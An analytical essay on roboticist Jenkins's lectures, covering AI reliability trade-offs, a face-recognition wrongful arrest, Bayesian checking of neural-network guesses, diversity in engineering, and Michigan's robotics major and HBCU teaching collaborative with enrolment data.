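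He then gave the human system a failure rate of one serious incident in 100 million flights, though he suspected the true rate was two or three times better, and the AI a rate of one in a million. A couple of people changed their minds. Finally, he lowered the AI's reliability to about 98 per cent, the figure he attributed to current neural networks, with no pilot like Captain Sullenberger, who landed a crippled airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, to take over.

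Rates like these are hard to feel. Assuming 25,000 passenger flights a day, a round figure near the US total, they become:

| Crew | Failure rate | Expected failures per day | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 in 100 million | 0.00025 | One in about 11 years |
| AI | 1 in a million | 0.025 | One every 40 days |
| AI at 98% | 2 in 100 | 500 | One every three minutes |

The people who kept their hands up for the AI at one in a million made a reasonable choice. US regulators value preventing a death at over $10 million, so an extra one-in-a-million risk of dying is equivalent to a loss of roughly $10 for a passenger, who would save $450 and four hours. But the same risk would mean a crash every 40 days, which no country would accept. Jenkins didn't say whether travellers or aviation authorities should decide.

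The 2 per cent figure is also a little unfair. A flight involves many observations, and one error usually does no harm, so a network that mislabels 2 per cent of images doesn't crash 2 per cent of planes.

Jenkins concluded that the kind of AI should match the stakes. In Indiana University's transcript, he is content to use neural networks for shipping consumer goods, advertising or drafting a speaker's introduction. For driving a car, he may want model-based AI, whose behavior he can predict. Skilled people should make the decisions on an airliner, even if automation does most of the flying. Decisions about nuclear weapons need whole organizations of people, never a single decision-maker, human or machine.

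Jenkins's rule of thumb is sensible, but its categories overlap more than they seem to. He himself explained that earlier self-driving cars could map a street well but could not tell a tree from a cyclist, and that neural networks fixed this. A model-based car therefore still needs a neural network to see. He would also let an AI fly a plane carrying his socks, but a cargo plane that fails can crash into somebody's house.

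Jenkins's rule is harder to apply to police work. In September 2019, according to the ACLU complaint, Detroit banned face recognition in cases of non-violent theft, after the search that produced Williams's name but before his arrest. The department thus kept an untrustworthy tool for serious crimes, where it most wants a lead. Jenkins's rule implies the opposite policy, since a false accusation of murder does more damage than one of shoplifting. Using the search only to suggest where to look could reconcile the two, but the state police report already described its result that way, and Williams was arrested anyway.

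Human judgment didn't prevent his arrest either, though an analyst, two supervisors, a detective, a consultant, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had some part in the case beforehand. An audience member asked Jenkins why he counted people as "good" when they can't always explain themselves. Jenkins conceded that his triangle was only meant to get people thinking, but answered that you can go back and forth with a person until they know what you mean. He said even generative AI couldn't yet design an advertising campaign or plan a whole course with its schedule and exams, though it might be on its way.

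It has since arrived, and by late 2026 AI agents routinely do planning jobs like these and ask users what they mean. A picture he used on both evenings is also dated. An image generator had drawn fillets when asked for salmon swimming down a river. His other complaint has held up better, because a system's average performance can improve a great deal without anyone knowing which of its answers are wrong.

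### Guessing and checking

Jenkins's own remedy is the method behind his household-sorting robot, in which a particle filter checks a neural network's guesses. Each guess covers what an object might be and where it is, which takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. The filter treats each guess as a hypothesis:

1. It works out what the camera should see if the hypothesis were true.
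2. It compares this with what the camera does see and gives the hypothesis a weight.
3. It discards the poor hypotheses, makes slightly altered copies of the good ones, and repeats the process until they settle around an answer.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand by how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose the network gives a 70 per cent chance that an object is a detergent bottle and 30 per cent that it is a can of Comet. If the camera image is four times as likely with Comet as with detergent, the scores are 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 4, which gives Comet a probability of about 63 per cent. The network's first choice was wrong, but the system could correct it because it had kept the alternative.

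Jenkins illustrated the coming "third wave" of AI with a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. He said that today we usually just take the best answer, but a good system would report both readings, with reasons and a degree of confidence for each.

The method can't correct every kind of mistake. When the robot put the Comet with the laundry things, it may well have recognised the can correctly but been wrong about where it belongs. Checking the camera image again wouldn't fix that.

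Face recognition is an even harder case. The Michigan system gave the analyst 486 candidates with a similarity score for each, and by King's account she didn't use the scores. NIST explains that such scores aren't probabilities, so a system that gave accurate probabilities would be an improvement. But no inference can recover details that the camera never captured. Jenkins made this point with a grainy picture of President Obama that researchers' software had sharpened into someone else's face. Checking the Williams match required evidence from outside the picture. According to his complaint, Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and a detective could have found that out.

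### Diverse teams and biased systems

Near the end of the lecture, someone asked whether bias could come from a system's design as well as its data. Jenkins said he was an academic who didn't build anything real, then answered that diverse teams make better products because they bring more perspectives. His idea of a diverse team included economists, designers and cognitive scientists as well as people of different backgrounds. In his 2020 interview with Michigan Engineering, he had predicted more specifically that a workforce representative of society would produce better and potentially fairer face recognition.

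The most direct test is an experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* About 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict people's performance in mathematics, and the researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and advice. Most of the bias in the resulting 8.2 million predictions came from biased training data. Women and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than the others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

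This supports a weaker claim than the one Jenkins usually makes. A mixed team may do better because its members' mistakes partly cancel out, but hiring a Black engineer doesn't make the software fair to Black people. However, the engineers worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether a colleague would have objected to the data. Jenkins seems to think mixed teams help through such objections, which is plausible.

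Face recognition provides some evidence for the same conclusion. In a 2019 study, NIST found that most programs had high false match rates for East Asian faces, but several developed in China had low ones. The developers' backgrounds might explain this, but so might their training photographs, which probably included far more Chinese faces. If the photographs explain the difference and someone noticed the problem, a homogeneous team could fix it by collecting better ones.

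In the same interview, Jenkins attributed the result of the 2016 presidential election to the lack of diversity in computing. He argued that Facebook and other companies had skewed the result, and that if more women and minorities had been in the room, someone would have objected to what the companies were doing with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

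For this claim to be true, a more diverse staff would have had to object, the company would have had to listen, and the data would have had to change enough votes. Jenkins gave no evidence for any of these steps. The election was decided by fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, so a small influence like this one could have decided it, but so could dozens of others. He admitted that the claim might sound drastic, and it is best read as a guess.

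### Takeover, surveillance and war

People often ask Jenkins whether robots will take over the world. In his first Indiana lecture he said no, because they aren't nearly smart enough, but admitted that ChatGPT had made him rethink a little. When an audience member pressed him, he said he couldn't call it impossible but believed we have control over these systems. "Maybe I just don't want to answer that question," he added. People who worry about a takeover doubt that this control will last as the systems become more capable, and he gave no argument that it will.

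He was more worried that AI would put power in the hands of a few people who no longer need the rest of society to get things done. War keeps him up at night for a similar reason. A government that sends soldiers loses the lives of its citizens, he said, and this holds it back from terrible decisions. If it can send machines, much of that restraint disappears. In both cases, the need for other people, who are expensive and can refuse, limits what the powerful can do. AI that is fast, cheap and good would remove this limit, even if it never made a mistake and always obeyed its owner.

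Jenkins also said he was very worried about face recognition, and about AI that decides on loans, jobs, university admissions and prison sentences. When someone at the second lecture asked about the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems according to their risk, he said he wasn't qualified to design such rules. He feared that regulating too fast would stifle innovation and let other countries overtake the United States, and that having no rules would bring a "Wild West" of civil rights violations and disinformation. He said "we have to do something", and wanted lawyers, economists and others to work out what to do and adjust it over time.

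Another listener asked Jenkins what safeguards he had against the companies that fund university research. He replied that most of the money comes from the Department of Defense and from corporations, and that all he could do was choose good partners. He said he had "no safeguards against the potential dystopian future".

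## Opening robotics through teaching, in talks from 2024 to 2026

Jenkins had a plan for training the people who will build these machines, though he had no safeguards to offer. He set out the plan in his first Indiana lecture, on 29 October 2024, under the slogan "the classroom is the catalyst". He said that if professors show students how to do something new, the students will trust them enough to take their advice, and later to explore open questions with them.

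Jenkins began by saying that he loves innovation and feels a duty to widen opportunity, but has to weigh both against economic incentives. Ideally the three would balance, he said, but computing and robotics mostly pursue innovation and money. To illustrate this, he cited the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which a chief executive promises to make the world a better place through "minimal message-oriented transport layers". Jenkins admitted that he had built exactly that in rosbridge.

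### Few Black students in a crowded subject

Jenkins blamed high salaries for the rush into computer science. He said graduates start on more than $100,000, and he thought the subject had about a tenth of Michigan's students. University reports support both figures. The University of Michigan's *CSE Climate, Diversity, Equity and Inclusion Report AY 2019-2020* (2024) gives a median salary of $101,000 for new computer science graduates in 2018–19. In early 2024 the university had 3,364 computing majors, about a tenth of the 33,730 undergraduates counted in its *Enrollment Headcounts by Degree Level & School / College* (2025).

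Then he counted the students who look like him. In 2020 there were 39 among more than 2,500 majors, and by 2024 he thought there were about 50 among more than 3,300. Both work out at 1.5 per cent. The 2020 report and the University of Michigan's *CSE Climate and DEI Report 2023 2024* (2024) give the full counts:

| Term | Computing majors | Black majors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2020 | 2,586 | 39 | 1.5% |
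| Fall 2021 | 2,752 | 44 | 1.6% |
| Winter 2023 | 3,250 | 40 | 1.2% |
| Fall 2023 | 3,135 | 49 | 1.6% |
| Winter 2024 | 3,364 | 59 | 1.8% |

Jenkins seems to have paired the Black enrolment of one term with the total for the next, which made the latest share look slightly lower than it was. The number of Black majors grew by almost half in the year to winter 2024, around the time the department began admitting first-year students directly. But that was only 19 more students, and the share was still far below the national average of 4.7 per cent in the 2020 report for departments that award doctorates. At 4.7 per cent, Michigan would have had about 120 Black majors in 2020.

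The totals include international students, whom the university counts separately from any racial group. Without them, the share rises to 1.9 per cent in 2020 and 2.2 per cent in 2024. In 2025, Black students made up 6.2 per cent of Michigan's undergraduates, apparently counting only domestic students (University of Michigan, 2025), so their share of computing was about a third of their share of the university.

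High pay alone can't explain this, because it ought to attract Black students as much as anyone. It could contribute indirectly, if the crowding it causes makes a subject harder for students who arrive with less mathematics. Apte (2021), in *(Solving for) Equity*, a magazine article on the Michigan curriculum, cites Stanford research on high-poverty schools with many Black and Hispanic pupils. Many of these schools offer no Advanced Placement courses, which let pupils earn university credit in subjects such as calculus. Students from richer schools can arrive having already completed part of the calculus.

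Michigan's surveys suggest that some of the loss happens after students arrive. In 2019–20, about 70 of the 2,594 students who gave their ethnicity at the start of introductory computing courses were Black, or 2.7 per cent. At the end of a theory course that majors take late in the degree, 2 of 456 were Black. At the introductory courses' rate there would have been about 12, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But these weren't the same students, many engineers take an introductory course without planning to major in computing, and a quarter of those in the theory course left the question blank. The University of Michigan still found a large drop several years later.

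Most of the missing students probably changed subject rather than leaving the university, since 97 or 98 per cent of all first-years return for a second year, according to the University of Michigan's *Student Body Characteristics* (2025). A better curriculum could address that switching. But if only 2.7 per cent of the beginners are Black, keeping every one of them would still leave computing with a much smaller share of Black students than the rest of the university.

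Michigan's voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 2006, so Jenkins could not have reserved places for Black students, but he and his colleagues could change what every student studies.

### The robotics major

Jenkins recalled asking the roboticist Holly Yanco what she thought of creating a robotics major (Jenkins and Cunningham). She responded by asking him what the best major for a roboticist was. He answered that a student would need four majors, in mathematics, computing, mechanical engineering and electrical engineering, plus a minor in psychology. Since nobody has time for that, the Michigan major takes the parts of each field that robotics requires.

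Jenkins and colleagues define robots as machines that perceive their surroundings, decide what to do and carry it out, working with people to raise "quality of life and productivity equitably across society". The equity clause makes more sense as an aim for the field than as a test of what counts as a robot, since a machine that helped only rich people would still be a robot. The core courses are organized by the technical part of the definition, with sensors and circuits in one, navigation in another and so on. Equity has to come in through who can take the courses and what students learn about users.

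The boldest choice was to teach linear algebra before calculus. Linear algebra handles many numbers at once, and robots use it constantly to work out where things are. If a robot turns 90 degrees to the left and then detects a wall 2 metres ahead, the wall is at (2, 0) relative to the robot. To place the wall on a map drawn before the turn, the robot changes each point (x, y) to (−y, x), which gives (0, 2), or 2 metres to the left. A real scan involves thousands of points and many angles, but the calculation still uses only multiplication and addition.

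Robotics 101 requires only school algebra. In their first project, students build a map from laser scans of the Michigan campus, and in a later one they balance a simulated Segway. They program in Julia, a free language that runs in a web browser, so they don't need an expensive laptop. Apte quotes Jessy Grizzle, the Michigan roboticist who wrote the textbook, as wanting to "break up the hegemony of calculus".

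Students still need a calculus course and calculus-based physics before they can declare the major, and the sample timetable has them taking calculus from the second term to the fourth. A student from a weaker school may benefit from a successful first term and a reason to learn calculus, but still has to pass it. The order of the courses also doesn't help students get into Michigan's engineering college.

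Students also work with real robots from the start. Jenkins's first research robot at Brown cost $400,000 in 2009, more than his house. The MBot, Michigan's small three-wheeled teaching robot, costs $360, and the department had 225 of them ready for the first term of the major. In Robotics 102, students first program an MBot to keep a fixed distance from a panel, so that it follows when someone pulls the panel away. Then they make it follow walls and find its way through a maze. Jenkins thinks many students feel defeated by mathematics because they can't see what it's for. With a cheap robot they can see it, and students whose schools had no robotics club get the experience that others got at 15.

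The last main choice was to teach work with people and the ethics of robots in the second year. Robotics 204 teaches students to listen to users, as Jenkins did with Henry Evans, and find out what they need, then design something with a team and consider whom it might harm. Jenkins and Cunningham discuss the possibility that the right answer is a change of procedure rather than a robot. The course is more about whom robots serve than who gets to build them, but students who took other introductory courses can still enter it and then the major, so deciding late doesn't set them back.

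Jenkins did not expect other professors to copy this without an incentive. When someone at Indiana asked how to teach ethics to engineers, he said that most of his colleagues want to be good teachers but have no incentive to think of this as important. He said that won't change until funding agencies and promotion committees really judge professors on it. In 2024 he still thought, as he had in 2020, that funding would have to change. For now, he said, he would accept whatever progress he could make and concentrate on one course.

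### How a teaching collaborative works

Jenkins says the distributed teaching collaborative began with an idea that nobody at Michigan had thought of, building a robot that felt Black. The idea came from students of Todd Shurn, who teaches computer science at Howard University and whom Jenkins met through a mathematician at Princeton. The students had been working with Carnegie Mellon on a robot receptionist and found it sterile. Jenkins said they would need kinematics, planning, linear algebra and differential equations, and Shurn replied that this was too much maths and not really what they wanted.

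Jenkins took this as a reason to change how universities teach mathematics. This was generous, since he could have concluded that the students weren't serious. But the students had asked how a robot might express a culture, and he responded with a linear algebra course, which addressed his own question instead of theirs. He didn't say whether anyone has built the robot.

He then suggested to Dwayne Joseph, a mathematician at Morehouse College, that they teach linear algebra together. Michigan Engineering's *Diversifying robotics with a one-of-a-kind collaborative teaching model* (2024) describes how the arrangement has developed:

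1. Professors at different colleges prepare a course together. Grizzle and Joseph taught the first one in autumn 2020, to 39 students at Michigan, 12 at Morehouse and one at Spelman College.
2. They put the materials online for anyone to use and adapt.
3. Each college offers the course to its own students. In Robotics 102, students watch lectures in their own time and program robots in class, while Michigan's teaching assistants help online.
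4. Michigan provides the robots and helps the teachers prepare. Participants from four colleges spent a week there in June 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *Robotics Distributed Teaching Collaborative Summer Session* (2023). They practised the programming languages and agreed on terms, so that students everywhere could understand the same homework.
5. The partner college takes over. Morehouse now runs its linear algebra course independently, and some of its students were teaching assistants when Howard first offered Robotics 101.

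Jenkins describes this as separating the development of a course from its delivery, as programmers do when they share open-source software. A professor with four courses a term doesn't have to design a fifth, but still has to teach it. In the 2026 interview, Jenkins listed about a dozen systems that a modern course involves, from grading software to student chat. A college still has to find time for that work, perhaps by dropping something else.

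Michigan also benefits from the collaborative. Jenkins says that professors at teaching colleges are often better teachers than he is, because they teach so much more, and that he gets to know students he would like to recruit. After teaching them, he can mentor them and invite them to Michigan for summer research. If that goes well, they can apply to graduate school with a professor there who knows their work. Professors can keep recruiting from their own courses because the collaborative brings those courses to colleges that didn't have them.

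Jenkins told the story of an instructor called Jamie to show how mentoring can help later on. He met her when she was a doctoral student at Michigan Tech and thought she would become a star. She left with a master's degree, for reasons he doesn't know, and went to teach high school. Jenkins stayed in touch and hired her when the University of Michigan needed someone to teach linear algebra. She now helps students from HBCUs get into graduate school. He used to talk about a "pipeline" into science but now prefers "pathways", because people like Jamie leave and come back. But her return depended on one professor who remembered her and had a job to offer, and a shared course doesn't guarantee either.

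### Results so far

The major had more than 200 students by October 2024, two years after its launch, and Jenkins expected it to become the third or fourth largest in the engineering college. By spring 2025, 74 students had graduated, according to Michigan Robotics' *Careers & Outcomes*. The department's website now lists 221 majors, so growth may have slowed. That is about half of the 435 that Jenkins and colleagues had called a conservative long-run estimate.

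None of these figures shows whether the major is more diverse than others. The department lists where its graduates went to work or study, but gives no breakdown by race. *Graduate Robotics Engineering Programs at University of Michigan-Ann Arbor*, a page on the commercial website College Factual, has some figures for graduate degrees in one unstated year. Two of the 39 domestic students who earned master's degrees were Black, as were two of the seven who earned doctorates. That is a higher share than in undergraduate computing, but the numbers are tiny. The doctoral students had also probably started before the collaborative could have helped them.

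Jenkins told his Indiana audience that the linear algebra course has about 200 students a term at Michigan and that, through the collaborative, "we teach about 100 students per year" at HBCUs. Cumulative figures that Michigan Engineering published that month imply lower annual numbers. Since 2020, Robotics 101 had reached nearly 1,000 students at Michigan and 185 at HBCUs (57 at the Atlanta colleges, 76 at Howard and 52 at Florida A&M), or about 45 a year at HBCUs. Jenkins may have meant the latest year, or included other courses. His Michigan figure is also well above the average there, which suggests that both of his figures reflect recent growth.

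Even 185 is a respectable number, about 16 per cent of everyone who had taken the course and three times the number of Black computing majors at Michigan in early 2024, though taking one course is much less than completing a major. Most of these students attend other colleges, some of which have no engineering degree, so the Michigan major could not have reached them. Berea College in Kentucky, another partner, isn't an HBCU. It charges no tuition and mainly serves students from Appalachia, so the model can help poor students of any race.

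It is unclear how much the model helps. In 2022 Jenkins reported that students at Morehouse and Berea were doing just as well as those at Michigan, and that discovering this gave them confidence. He published no grades with this, and the early students were an unusual group because some, according to Apte, were already considering a dual degree with Michigan Engineering. Grizzle argued that remote students don't get a second-class education, because 80 per cent of Michigan's own students choose to attend remotely. But those students can still walk into office hours, where Jenkins thinks much of the learning happens. A better defence of the model is that the partner colleges have their own professors in the room.

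The most important missing numbers are how many of the partner colleges' students went on to graduate school in robotics or AI, and how many would have gone anyway. Because the colleges joined in different years, one could fairly test this by comparing each college's graduate school applications before and after it joined, and checking them against similar colleges that haven't joined. The curriculum paper promised annual surveys of everyone who had taken a robotics course at Michigan, including those who then chose another subject, but no results have turned up.

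Funding is another weakness of Jenkins's plan. The major, which mainly serves Michigan's own students, is secure because it is in the university's annual budget. The collaborative, which reaches HBCUs, has relied on Amazon, the Toyota Research Institute, the Sloan Foundation and private donors, and has to keep finding sponsors. Jenkins said in 2024 that "we won't be able to continue sustaining and expanding courses without supporters". He needs permanent staff and more instructors more than money for robots, which cost only $3,600 for a class of 20 working in pairs.

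### After the Indiana lecture

In 2025 the University of Michigan closed its diversity offices and ended an eight-year diversity programme. *U-M has a long history of student activism to diversify and improve* (The Bug, 2026) traces the programme to a 2013 social media campaign by the Black Student Union. The engineering college had its own diversity plan, which promised "an equity-centered engineering mindset" (Michigan Engineering, 2024).

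The closure does not appear to have ended the major or the collaborative. Both belong to the robotics department, and most of the collaborative's money came from outside. Since winter 2026, students at other colleges have been able to transfer directly into the major, according to Michigan Robotics' *Robotics Undergraduate Program*. This could help people who start at a community college. The collaborative should be easier to defend in court than the grant rule Jenkins proposed in 2020, because students of any race can take its courses. The closure could still do indirect harm. Amazon and Toyota said in 2024 that they were paying for a more diverse workforce, and federal policy has since turned against programmes with that aim.

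In the interview published in March 2026, more than five years after the first shared course, Jenkins said he was still "working on establishing" the collaboratives. He now also presented them as a way to make higher education more affordable and efficient. That claim is reasonable for developing courses, since colleges can share lectures instead of each writing their own, but weaker for teaching them, because he also insisted in the interview that students need an instructor's personal attention.

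According to the MIDAS abstract, the lecture announced for November 2026 would cover the major and what Jenkins had learned about using AI in teaching from running a huge AI conference. The abstract also mentioned "mutation assessments", a new experiment in his current course that tests whether students understand projects that AI agents have coded for them. The name probably comes from mutation testing, in which programmers introduce small faults into software to see whether their tests catch them. A student might have to explain what a changed line would make the robot do.

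The beginners Jenkins wants to attract can now get an MBot through a maze in the first week by asking an AI agent to write the code, even if they have never programmed. This removes one advantage of classmates who learned to program at school, but professors can no longer tell who needs help by checking whose robot works.
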